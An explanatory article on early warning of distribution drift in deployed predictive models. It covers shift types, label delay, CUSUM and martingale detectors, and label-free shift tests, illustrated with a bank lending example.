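# Early Warning That a Deployed Model's World Has Changed

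## What does it mean for a model's world to change, and why do metrics lag?

A predictive model is a rule fitted to past records and applied to new cases. A bank, for example, uses records of which earlier borrowers repaid to fit a model that estimates the probability that a new applicant will default. The deployed model keeps applying the relation found in those records, whether or not borrowers still behave that way. But interest rates rise, new kinds of customers apply, and courts change the bankruptcy rules. Researchers call any change over time in the distribution of a model's input and outcome data *drift*. The usual evidence of drift, a fall in measured accuracy, tends to come late, so researchers working on early warning look for evidence that comes sooner.

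### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for what an application contains: income, existing debt, years in the job. Let Y be the *label*, the true outcome against which the bank scores a prediction: 1 if the borrower defaults within twelve months, 0 if not. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of application and outcome. It splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

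The first version draws an application and then an outcome given that application. The second draws an outcome and then an application from people with that outcome. Any joint distribution can be written either way. González, Moreo and Sebastiani note in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) that the first is convenient when the inputs cause the outcome, and the second when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which of these component distributions changes.

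| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | In lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y \| X) | An advertising campaign brings in younger applicants, but any given file carries the same risk as before |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X \| Y) | Defaults double, but defaulters' files look as they always did, and so do repayers' |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X) and P(X \| Y) | Neither conditional distribution | Floating interest rates rise, and debts that borrowers used to manage now sink them |

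These kinds of shift can overlap. Label shift, for example, also changes P(Y | X). Suppose that 30% of defaulters and 10% of repayers have heavy debts. When 5% of all borrowers default, an applicant with heavy debts defaults with probability (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10), or about 14%. If the overall default rate doubles to 10% and nothing else changes, that probability rises to 25%. The bank can correct for this by rescaling the model's probabilities once it knows the new default rate, whereas correcting for concept shift generally requires new labelled cases. Covariate and label shift can also coincide when the inputs of the two classes never overlap. González and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by requiring covariate shift to change P(X | Y).

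The names for these changes vary. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift". Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, list "real drift" as a name for changes in P(Y | X) and "virtual drift" for changes in P(X). They use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution, while Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, reserve it for a change in P(Y | X) when the distribution of inputs stays the same, though they concede that in practice the inputs often change too.

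None of these shifts is necessarily harmful. If the advertising campaign attracts applicants whose files are easy to judge, accuracy goes up. Dolin and colleagues therefore set up two separate statistical tests, one for whether the distribution has changed since launch and one for whether performance has fallen by more than a threshold τ, which the user sets at the smallest drop that matters. A *harmful shift* is drift that worsens a stated performance measure by more than τ. A detector can correctly identify drift without giving the bank any evidence about whether it is harmful.

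### A changed world and a changed model

A jump in the bank's default predictions could have four different causes. Parliament may have made bankruptcy easier, so that defaults move to a new level and stay there. This is a *regime change*, a lasting change in the process that generates the data. Wages and prices may have crept upward, so that an income of 40,000 is worth slightly less each year, which is slow drift. A flood may have made a whole region miss one instalment before payments went back to normal, which is a passing shock. Or the bank's engineers may have released code that puts monthly income in a field that used to hold yearly income, in which case nothing has happened to the borrowers.

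Regime changes and passing shocks look the same in their first weeks. They differ in how long they last, which can only be observed by waiting. Drift detection has traditionally aimed at changes that persistently degrade a model, according to *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring practice. Every early alarm is therefore partly a guess that the change will last. Epidemiologists face the same problem. *The impact of signal variability on COVID-19 epidemic growth rate estimation* describes the standing risk of mistaking a random fluctuation in sewage data for a real rise in infections. Seasons add to the difficulty, because an old distribution can return every December. Hinder and colleagues add that two people who sample the same source over the same period but at different frequencies may disagree on whether it drifted.

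In one borderline case, a credit bureau revises its scoring formula, and all the scores the bank receives shift by twenty points. The borrowers are the same, but the model's input data have changed. Hinder and colleagues count such changes in the "sensors" as drift, alongside changes in the observed process and its environment.

The bank can check whether its own software has changed by storing raw inputs with the outputs they produced, then later running those inputs through the current system. If the outputs differ, the model or the code around it has changed. If they match but live predictions have shifted, the shift comes from the incoming data. A system with random outputs, such as a chatbot, needs many runs and a comparison of how often each output occurs.

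A frozen test set works on the same principle. Before launch, developers hold back n labelled cases and compute the model's error on them, (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ], where f is the model and 1[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Every xᵢ and yᵢ comes from the distribution at the time of collection, so the score estimates the error under that distribution, no matter when it is computed. A bank whose model had 92% accuracy at launch would get 92% again during a wave of defaults. Rerunning the test is a decent way to check the software, because the data stay fixed, but it can't detect a change in the world.

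### Why refreshed metrics lag

The obvious repair is to score the model on recent loans. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, describe what then stands in the way with a product of two factors. The label of case k is available at time t only if

1[k + Δₖ ≤ t] × Aₖ = 1

where Δₖ is the *label delay*, the time between the prediction and the arrival of its label, and Aₖ is 1 if anyone ever supplies a label for that case and 0 otherwise.

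The delay before true labels arrive varies widely by field. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts it at several days for most card transactions, months to years for insurance claims, and possibly years for clinical predictions. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) examines how this delay affects an alarm in a simulated mental-health application. The model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and a detector was set to fire once precision had dropped by more than 5%. With instant labels, it fired soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several simulation steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it did not fire before the simulation ended.

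Averaging adds to the wait. Suppose that on 1 January the bank opens a new sales channel whose applicants the model misjudges, and the error rate on new loans jumps from 5% to 8%. The bank reports the error over the latest three months of loans that have reached their twelve-month mark. The reported figure stays at 5% for a year because no loan from the new channel has reached that mark. By the middle of the following February, half the window is new and the figure is 6.5%. It reaches 8% in April, fifteen months after the change. Exponential fading, which multiplies the weight of every older case by a constant α each time a new one arrives, phases old cases out gradually but still lags. With α = 0.98, about 34 new labels have to arrive before the metric reflects half of a sudden change. Shorter windows react faster but give more false alarms.

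Short windows may also contain no rare outcomes. If a share p of loans default, independently of one another, a window of W loans contains no defaults with probability (1 − p)ᵂ, as Prati and de Faria show. For p = 2% and W = 100, that probability is 13%. In such a window, the model's recall (the share of actual defaults it caught) is zero divided by zero. Some standard software silently reports this as 0, which can look like a collapse in performance. Empty windows are much more common when the rare outcomes are clustered. In one of Prati and de Faria's simulations, with outcomes at about 8% of cases and windows of 60 cases, the formula for independent arrivals predicts under 1% empty windows, but clustered arrivals produced 57.6%.

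Averaging over groups can also hide a change. Suppose the self-employed make up 5% of borrowers and the model's error rate on them triples from 10% to 30%. The overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which would look like ordinary variation on most dashboards. Dolin and colleagues raise the same concern about patient subgroups in medicine. Pooled measures can also improve when conditions get worse. Take a model that catches 80% of defaulters and wrongly flags 10% of repayers. If the default rate doubles from 5% to 10% by pure label shift, those two figures stay the same, but precision rises from 30% to 47% even as the bank's losses grow. For this reason, Prati and de Faria monitor recall and specificity (the share of repayers the model correctly clears), which do not depend on how common default is.

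The last cause is selection, and waiting does not fix it. An applicant whom the bank rejects because of the model never gets the chance to default, so Aₖ = 0 permanently for that case. Prati and de Faria say that a metric computed on the available labels is merely out of date if neither the delay nor the choice of which labels arrive depends on the model or the label, and biased otherwise. If the model starts to reject good applicants, the bank cannot detect this from its accuracy on approved loans. Approving a small random sample of the applicants the model would reject provides some of the missing labels, though some of these loans will go bad. A milder bias arises even among approved loans, because a default becomes known in the month it happens and a repayment only at month twelve. A bank that counts whatever labels it has will therefore overestimate the default rate.

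### The same lags in safety metrics

Developers of chatbots and similar systems often track safety with a frozen test set, a fixed list of prompts such as requests for dangerous instructions, and report how many the model refuses. If users have since found new ways to phrase such requests, or a different population has begun to use the system, the refusal rate on the old list stays the same, apart from random variation in the outputs. The rate does change when the developer changes the model or its filters.

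Incident counts are about current harms, but they have the same problems as late and selective labels. Someone has to suffer a harm, connect it with the system and report it, and a database then has to accept the report. The count is roughly the number of uses, times the rate of harm per use, times the chance that a harm gets reported. A burst of press interest can raise the chance of reporting while the rate of harm stays flat. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which summarises US government workshops on monitoring, quotes a participant's complaint that recorded incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". It also cites researchers who point out that each incident database applies its own criteria, and that a harm spread thinly over thousands of people may be invisible in any single case. A steady incident count is therefore weak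 evidence of a steady rate of harm.

### Leading indicators and lead time

A *leading indicator* is a signal that moves before the measure one cares about, a *coincident indicator* moves with it, and a *lagging indicator* moves after it. Which term applies to a signal depends on the target measure. If the bank's target is the model's true error rate on loans it is granting today, the twelve-month default figure lags. A second opinion from human underwriters on a sample of today's applications would be roughly coincident, provided the underwriters are right. A rush of enquiries from an unfamiliar town might lead. Missed second instalments appear some ten months before the official default label, so they lead the metric, but by then the bank has already made the bad loans.

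An indicator's *lead time* is how far ahead of the target measure it gives a usable signal, after subtracting its own processing delay. Sewage testing for the coronavirus shows how much the subtraction matters. *Wastewater pandemic preparedness* reports leads of 2 to 14 days over case reports, and an argument that four days is the most plausible figure. In the care homes studied in *Wastewater Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 at Long-Term Care Facilities*, results took a median of 26 hours for Tuesday samples and 74 hours for Friday samples, because the laboratory closed at weekends. If the four days run from sampling, a Tuesday sample gives almost three days of warning and a Friday sample less than one.

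An indicator that leads at one stage can lag at another. Sewage measurements usually lead while a wave of infection builds, but *Wastewater-based Epidemiology for COVID-19 Surveillance and Beyond* notes that they can lag once the wave recedes, because people keep shedding virus after they recover. A common way to determine which series leads is to shift one in time against the other and find where they match best. *Correlations between Wastewater Concentrations of Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Viruses* did this for offsets of up to 35 days in either direction, and counted sewage as leading only if it came first at every near-best offset. That standard is sensible, but a good match in hindsight doesn't show that sewage data could have provided an alarm someone could act on at the time.

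Three fields have built their methods around this problem. One is concept-drift detection, the branch of machine learning that designs alarms for changes in a data stream. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) observes that most of the field's methods take the model's error rate as input, so they have to wait for labels. A smaller group monitors inputs or predictions, which leaves users to guess what a change there means for accuracy.

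Disease surveillance is the continuous collection of health data so that authorities can act on outbreaks. Case counts lag infections because people are counted only after they fall ill, get tested and are reported. Agencies therefore also monitor earlier signs, such as traces of pathogens in sewage and unconfirmed reports of unusual illness.

Nowcasting means estimating the present value of a quantity, such as national output, before the official figure comes out. Central banks do this routinely. Economists combine data series that come out sooner, and they test their methods on *vintages*, datasets as they stood on a given date, because statistical offices later revise the numbers.

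### The state of practice

NIST AI 800-4, a workshop summary by Rao and colleagues, is the fullest recent account of how organisations monitor AI systems after release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, published it in March 2026. The Center held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for outside specialists and one for a larger consortium, and reviewed 87 papers. The summary gives total attendance as over 250, though its figures for the separate workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and passages from the papers into themes. The summary catalogues difficulties that practitioners report, but does not measure how common each one is or how well any method works.

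Rao and colleagues describe drift as a barrier to checking whether a system still works as intended. Their short passage rests on a remark by Dolin and colleagues that detecting shifts in the data is an early challenge of monitoring, and on questions from participants. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Another asked what happens to drift monitoring when alarms quickly trigger interventions. That is a fair worry, since a bank that adjusts its model after each alarm changes the record it would use to judge the alarms. Dolin and colleagues cover only predictive models in medicine and explicitly exclude language models, whereas Rao and colleagues write mainly with generative systems in mind. Rao and colleagues therefore offer very little about drift in generative systems beyond the fact that practitioners find it hard.

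It is more informative about the lack of agreed methods. Participants described no trusted standards for monitoring, no settled baselines or thresholds for action, and too few reliable labels to score against. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said. They did not agree on how often to check a system or what to do about an anomaly. Medicine is not obviously ahead of other fields. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US drug regulator had a plan for surveillance after release. Little had changed by November 2026, when NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 people about incidents with "super intelligence" systems, still listed monitoring, evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as future work.

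Rao and colleagues also repeat a suggestion from the literature that useful monitoring methods may already exist in other fields, framed differently. Epidemiology and central-bank economics are obvious places to look, because people in both fields have long had to act before their official figures arrive.

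## How fast can a change be detected without too many false alarms?

If the bank raises an alarm after three bad loans in a row, it will detect a real deterioration within days but also raise many false alarms. Its alarms will usually be right, but late, if it waits for three hundred bad loans. Engineers met this trade-off in factory quality control in the 1920s, and statisticians have since worked out how much delay a given level of protection against false alarms requires.

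### The CUSUM detector

The earliest method, the Shewhart chart, triggers an alarm when a single observation falls outside fixed limits. Because it ignores earlier observations, it can take very long to detect small changes (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*). The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up weak evidence from successive observations.

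Let f₀ be the distribution of the data before the change and f₁ the distribution after it. For each new case x, the detector computes the log-likelihood ratio ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is positive if x is more probable after the change than before. It adds this number to a running total W, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold b:

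Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0

Suppose the bank's model is wrong on 5% of loans and the bank wants to detect a rise to 8%. Each error adds log(0.08/0.05) = 0.47 to the total, and each correct prediction subtracts 0.032, so about fifteen correct predictions cancel one error. The total keeps falling back to zero while errors come once in twenty loans, but climbs when they come once in twelve or thirteen. Without the reset at zero, years of good performance would build up a large negative total, which new errors would have to cancel before any alarm.

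In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated a stream whose mean rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500, a change too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised an alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it gave a false alarm at observation 112 on the same data.

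### How long detection takes

The usual measure of protection against false alarms is the *average run length* (ARL), the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. At 100 cases a day, an ARL of 100,000 means a false alarm about every 1,000 days. Setting b to the natural logarithm of the desired ARL guarantees an ARL at least that large.

After the change, the total rises by an average of D(f₁‖f₀) = Σ f₁(x) log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) per case. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution lies from the old one. The total has to climb to log(ARL), so

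detection delay ≈ log(ARL) / D(f₁‖f₀)

Xie and colleagues cite Tze Leung Lai's proof that no detector can beat this worst-case average delay in the limit of very long run lengths.

Suppose the bank grants 100 loans a day and can score each prediction after 90 days. It wants an ARL of 100,000, whose natural logarithm is 11.5. It runs one CUSUM on the model's errors and another on the share of borrowers under 25.

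| Signal | Change | D(f₁‖f₀) | Cases needed | Label delay | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% to 8% | 0.0081 | about 1,425 | 90 days | about 104 days |
| Share of under-25s | 10% to 20% | 0.0444 | about 260 | none | under 3 days |

Before the error-rate alarm sounds, the bank grants some 10,400 loans, about 310 of which the model misjudges only because of the change. The age alarm sounds a hundred days sooner, but it does not yet show whether the change is harmful, because the model may judge younger borrowers just as well as older ones. The age monitor can also miss a harmful change. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) note in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that a monitor without labels can detect only changes that involve the inputs. If borrowers of every kind began to default more often, the share of under-25s would stay the same.

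The delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 285 labelled cases, or just under three days, to the error-rate monitor's delay. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A rise half as large, from 5% to 6.5%, takes about 5,300 cases instead of 1,425.

These delays are cautious estimates, because a threshold of log(ARL) usually gives a longer run length than the bank asked for. Halme and Koivunen recommend using simulation to find the threshold that gives exactly the requested run length. At that lower threshold, a standard approximation gives a delay of about 700 cases for the error-rate monitor, plus the same 90-day wait for labels. Lai's limit becomes tight only at much longer run lengths.

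CUSUM needs only a stream of numbers, and epidemiologists also run it on wastewater measurements. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) applied it to the rate at which a breast-cancer detection model returned negative results. When that rate shifted abruptly by 1.5 standard deviations, a fairly large change, the alarm came within 5 days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. AIM-CU, a software tool that Prathapan presented for the US Food and Drug Administration, computes CUSUM settings from the false-alarm rate a hospital will accept and estimates the detection delay for a given drop in performance.

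### When the new distribution is unknown

The bank chose to look for an error rate of 8%. If the true rate moves to 6%, errors are too rare to outweigh the correct predictions, so the total keeps drifting down. This happens at any rate below about 6.4%, where only an unlucky run of errors can trigger an alarm. Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022) warn in *CGR-CUSUM* that wrong settings can also produce false alerts, in their case on charts of surgical outcomes.

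One remedy is to run several charts with different targets. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes this design for a system that reads medical scans. For each finding, one chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive output and another a halving. Both compare the output with the one expected for the patient's age and sex, so that an older group of patients does not by itself set off an alarm.

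The generalised likelihood ratio is a broader remedy. For every possible starting date of the change, the detector finds the new error rate that best fits the data since then and uses it to compute the evidence for a change. A mixture detector averages over candidate rates instead. Xie and colleagues note that neither version generally has a simple update rule like CUSUM's, so practitioners often consider only starting dates in a recent window.

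Detection also takes longer when parameters are unknown. According to a lower bound that Halme and Koivunen quote, with d unknown parameters the evidence has to reach about log(ARL) + (d/2) log log(ARL), plus a constant. At an ARL of 100,000, each unknown parameter adds 1.2 to the 11.5 needed when there are none. One unknown error rate therefore lengthens the delay by about a tenth, while a hundred unknown parameters would add 122 to the evidence required.

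### Many indicators at once

Suppose the bank monitors 50 unrelated indicators. If each gives a false alarm every 1,000 days, together they give one every 20 days. Raising every threshold by log 50, or 3.9, restores the original rate, but the age monitor then needs about 90 more cases to detect a change, and the error-rate monitor about 480 more.

Combining the indicators can speed up detection, but the best way to combine them depends on how many change. In simulations with 100 streams, Halme and Koivunen found that methods built to detect changes in a few streams were quickest when only one had changed. As more streams changed, those methods lost their advantage, while a method that pools weak evidence across all streams improved.

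The bank will also want to know which indicators have changed. Statisticians often control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among all findings. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that controlling this rate conflicts with having a finite ARL. If no indicator ever changes, a detector with a finite ARL still raises an alarm eventually, and everything it flags is false. Its worst-case false discovery rate is therefore 100%, however long its ARL.

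One proposal is to bound "error over patience", which is the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time. A bank that accepts a 10% false discovery rate over an expected 1,000 days would set the bound at 0.0001 per day. Because the allowed error grows with the length of monitoring, this guarantee is weaker than ordinary control of false discoveries, but it does distinguish a detector that errs in its first week from one that errs after three years.

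### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

An ARL has a similar weakness even for a single indicator, because it is only an average. A detector with a 50% chance of raising an alarm on the first case, and which otherwise stays silent for 200,000 cases, has an ARL of about 100,000. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) studies a class of detectors that cannot behave this way, which includes CUSUM with b = log(ARL). For these detectors, the probability of a false alarm within the first t cases is at most t divided by the guaranteed ARL, so the bank's chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 3%.

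Some users want to limit the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm. Repeating an ordinary statistical test cannot do that. If nothing changes for a year, 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level still have a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

A *test martingale* solves the problem with an imaginary gambler. She starts with a wealth of M₀ = 1 and bets on each observation before it arrives, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. Her expected wealth after each bet then equals her wealth before it, and she can never go into debt. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how lucky she can get:

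P(Mₜ/M₀ ≥ c at any time t) ≤ 1/c

A bank that raises an alarm only at a hundredfold gain therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, even if it checks after every loan and monitors forever.

The gambler needs a bet with known odds, and a *conformal test martingale* provides one by ranking the model's misses. The monitor measures how badly the model missed on each case, for instance by the distance between prediction and outcome, and computes p, the share of cases so far with a miss at least as large. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally probable, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects unusually large misses can place bets that multiply her wealth by 1.5 − p on each case. This factor averages 1 when nothing has changed. But if the model starts to miss badly and p stays near 0.1, her wealth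 grows by a factor of about 1.4 per case, or more than 100-fold in fourteen cases.

### The WATCH method

Any drift breaks exchangeability, so standard conformal martingales can raise alarms even when the drift is harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by weighting earlier cases. If young borrowers are now twice as common, the method counts the earlier misses on young borrowers twice when it computes p. The martingale then tests the narrower claim that both the relation between input and outcome is unchanged and the weights correctly describe the new mix of inputs.

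WATCH also runs a standard conformal martingale on the inputs alone and begins weighting when that martingale crosses a threshold. Together, the two martingales give a rough diagnosis. Prinster and colleagues infer concept shift if only the main martingale raises an alarm, and a covariate shift too extreme to correct by weighting if both do. This rule can mislead when a mild covariate shift and a concept shift happen together, since both martingales may then raise alarms.

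In a test on US medical-spending data, Prinster and colleagues made a harmless change to the mix of people after 500 cases. The standard martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. On images, WATCH raised no alarm under mild and moderate changes in brightness but did under severe ones. They also simulated concept shifts in three datasets and compared WATCH with a method that tests the model's losses directly, holding the lifetime false-alarm probability at 1% for both. WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect the shift, while the direct method needed 537 to 803. Standard conformal martingales were just as fast as WATCH, so WATCH's weighting prevents needless alarms but doesn't speed up detection. Versions designed for an ARL of 20,000 were closer in speed to the direct method. On bicycle-rental data, for example, they needed 156 cases and the direct method needed 154.

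These counts are all of labelled cases, so the bank would have to add its 90-day wait for labels. Prinster and colleagues have corrected their main theorem, which needs the extra assumption that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. The covariate-shift test in WATCH satisfies this assumption.

Tests of this kind can also check directly for harm. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm only when one can be confident that the model's average loss since launch exceeds its original loss by more than a set tolerance. It combines a few true labels with many machine-made ones. Because the average covers the whole period since launch, the alarm can come long after a change. If a model runs for 1,000 days at 5% error and then jumps to 8%, its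 average error since launch takes another 500 days to reach 6%.

### Why most alarms can be false

None of these guarantees gives the probability that a particular alarm is real, because that also depends on how often changes happen. Suppose a harmful change has a 2% chance of starting in any given week, and a weekly check detects 80% of such changes but also raises an alarm in 5% of weeks without one. Then only about a quarter of alarms are real. It is easy to end up with a 5% false-positive rate. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) gives the 95th percentile of a signal's past values as an example of an alarm threshold, which 5% of readings exceed in stable conditions.

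Over 1,000 weeks, 20 changes occur and the check detects 16 of them. The other 980 weeks produce 49 false alarms, so only 16 of the 65 alarms, about one in four, are real. Detecting all 20 changes would raise that share only to 29%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. At the CUSUM example's rate of one false alarm per 1,000 days, or 0.7% a week, about 70% of alarms would be real. If a second indicator had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, the probability of a real change when both give an alarm would be 84%.

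### Setting the threshold by cost

A one-in-four alarm may still be worth investigating. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the net loss from missing a real change. The bank should act when the probability of a harmful change exceeds

p* = C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Investigating a false alarm takes staff time and money. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) describes an investigation in a hospital as joint work by the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians. Suppose an investigation costs the bank £20,000 and each extra misjudged loan costs £1,000. At three extra errors a day, learning of the change a hundred days sooner saves £300,000. An investigation is then worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds p* = £20,000/£300,000, or about 7%, so an alarm with a 25% chance of being real easily justifies one. The same alarm doesn't justify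 withdrawing the model straight away if that would cost £200,000, because p* would then be 67%. Economists face a similar choice between early and precise recession signals.

The bank can also use costs to choose the run length. For the error-rate CUSUM, making false alarms ten times rarer adds almost three days of delay, which costs about £8,600 per change, or £24 a day with one change every 50 weeks. Going from a false alarm every 100 days to one every 1,000 is worth it, because it saves £180 a day in investigations. Going further, to one every 10,000 days, would save only another £18 a day, less than the extra delay would cost. The cheapest run length is a little under 2,000 days.

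Albert Shiryaev generalised this reasoning in the 1960s. His detector minimises the probability of a false alarm plus λ times the expected delay, where λ is the harm done by one more period of delay divided by the harm done by a false alarm. If the chance of a change starting is the same in each period until one occurs, the best rule is to compute the probability that the change has already happened and raise an alarm when it crosses a fixed threshold. A threshold of 75% keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 25%, provided the bank is right about how often changes happen and what they look like.

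Shiryaev's loss gives each day of delay the same weight. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM for losses that compound, as they can in financial markets or a failing power grid. It adds a fixed amount to the running total at every step, with a threshold chosen to keep the desired run length.

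## What can unlabelled data reveal about accuracy?

The bank's age monitor raised its alarm a hundred days before the error-rate monitor because it needed no labels, but it covered only one field. An application has dozens of fields, and a change may affect only how they combine. For example, high incomes and high debts may each be as common as before but start to appear in the same applications. General statistical tests can detect such changes. It is harder to tell whether the model has become less accurate, and no method can do so from the inputs alone without an assumption about the kind of change.

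### Tests for a change in the inputs

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares two samples by means of a similarity score k(x, z), which equals 1 for identical files and falls towards 0 as they differ. Let X and X′ be independent draws from last year's applications, and Z and Z′ independent draws from this month's. Then

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] − 2 E[k(X, Z)]

If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the sum is zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.50 between two old files, 0.52 between two new files, and 0.41 between an old and a new file. MMD² is then 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.20. To check whether chance could produce this value, the bank pools all the files, splits them at random into two sets a thousand times, and recomputes MMD² for each split. If fewer than 50 splits reach 0.20, the change is significant at the 5% level. The test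 is poor at detecting changes in small groups, because a new kind of applicant who makes up 1% of the files barely changes the averages.

In a *classifier two-sample test*, the bank trains a classifier on half of the files to tell old from new, then tests it on the other half. If there are equal numbers of old and new files, accuracy well above 50% means that the two sets differ. Hinder and colleagues explain that drift exists exactly when the data and their time of arrival are statistically dependent, so a classifier that can predict from a file when it arrived has detected drift. The test will miss a change if the new batch is too small for the classifier to learn from.

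*Black-box shift detection* compares only the model's outputs, so it misses new kinds of applicants who receive the same mix of scores as the old ones. But if label shift is the only change, we can also calculate the new default rate from the outputs, without any new labels. The earlier model flags 80% of defaulters and 10% of repayers, so at a default rate of π it flags a share 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) of all applicants, which is 13.5% when π is 5%. If that share rises to 17%, solving for π gives a default rate of 10%.

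With more than two classes, the same calculation becomes w = C⁻¹q. Here q lists how often the model makes each prediction on the new data, C is a table of how often each prediction occurred together with each true class on the old data, and w gives the factor by which each class has become more or less common. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) states that this works when the model's average outputs for the different classes are linearly independent. A reasonably accurate model meets this condition. A model that flagged defaulters and repayers equally often would not, because its flag rate would stay the same at any default rate. The calculation also goes wrong if covariate shift caused the change. For example, an advertising campaign that attracts heavily indebted applicants can raise the flag rate to 17% without doubling defaults.

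All these tests detect harmless changes as readily as harmful ones, and with enough data they detect almost any change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test on the data gave a highly significant result, but none of the results mattered in practice.

### Why a pure concept shift is invisible

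Let T = g(X₁, …, Xₙ) be any statistic computed from n new inputs. It could be an MMD, a classifier's accuracy at telling old from new, or the model's average confidence, since a fixed model's outputs are themselves functions of the inputs. Let A be the set of values of T that trigger an alarm. Then

P(T ∈ A) = P((X₁, …, Xₙ) ∈ g⁻¹(A))

where g⁻¹(A) is the set of input sequences that give a value in A. The right-hand side depends only on the distribution of the inputs. If P(Y | X) changes and that distribution does not, the probability of an alarm stays exactly the same. A detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm therefore has a 1% chance of detecting the shift. Collecting more inputs or choosing a cleverer g makes no difference.

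Solozobov tested this case on 1.37 million loans from the US platform Lending Club, covering 11 years. When the outcomes changed but the loan files did not, monitors of the input fields, the scores, and the model's uncertainty and confidence gave exactly the same readings as before. This was guaranteed, because none of the monitors uses outcomes. The result therefore confirms the argument but gives no evidence about how often such shifts happen in lending.

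In practice, concept shifts often come with a change in the inputs. A rise in interest rates that makes existing borrowers more likely to default will probably also change who applies. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) points out that detectors without labels rely on the two kinds of change happening together. Even when they do, the detector responds only to the change in applicants, which can be small when the change in risk is large.

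### What makes accuracy estimable

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(Y | X) for that data. If two are possible, some classifier has a different accuracy under each.

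In the earlier example, 30% of defaulters and 10% of repayers had heavy debts and 5% of borrowers defaulted, so 11% of all files showed heavy debts. If that share rises to 12% and the files contain no other information, the default rate could be either of two values. Under covariate shift, the default risk for each kind of file stays the same, 13.6% with heavy debts and 3.9% without, so the overall default rate rises only slightly, to 5.1%. Under label shift, the share can reach 12% only if the default rate has doubled to 10%. A model that predicts repayment for everyone therefore has an error rate of either 5.1% or 10%. The files are consistent with both rates, so the bank can choose between them only if it knows something about the cause of the change.

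Once the bank has chosen between covariate shift and label shift, it can estimate the new error rate by reweighting its old labelled cases. Under covariate shift, it weights each case by P_new(x)/P_old(x). This fails for kinds of applicants who never appeared in the old data, since there are no cases to reweight. Under label shift, it weights each case by the factor w for its class. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) covers an intermediate case, in which the outcomes and a few of the inputs shift together.

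### Estimates from the model's confidence

If a model is right on 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%, and likewise at every other confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy. The fall in average confidence is therefore one of the simplest estimates of a fall in accuracy. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) lists this method as "difference of confidence".

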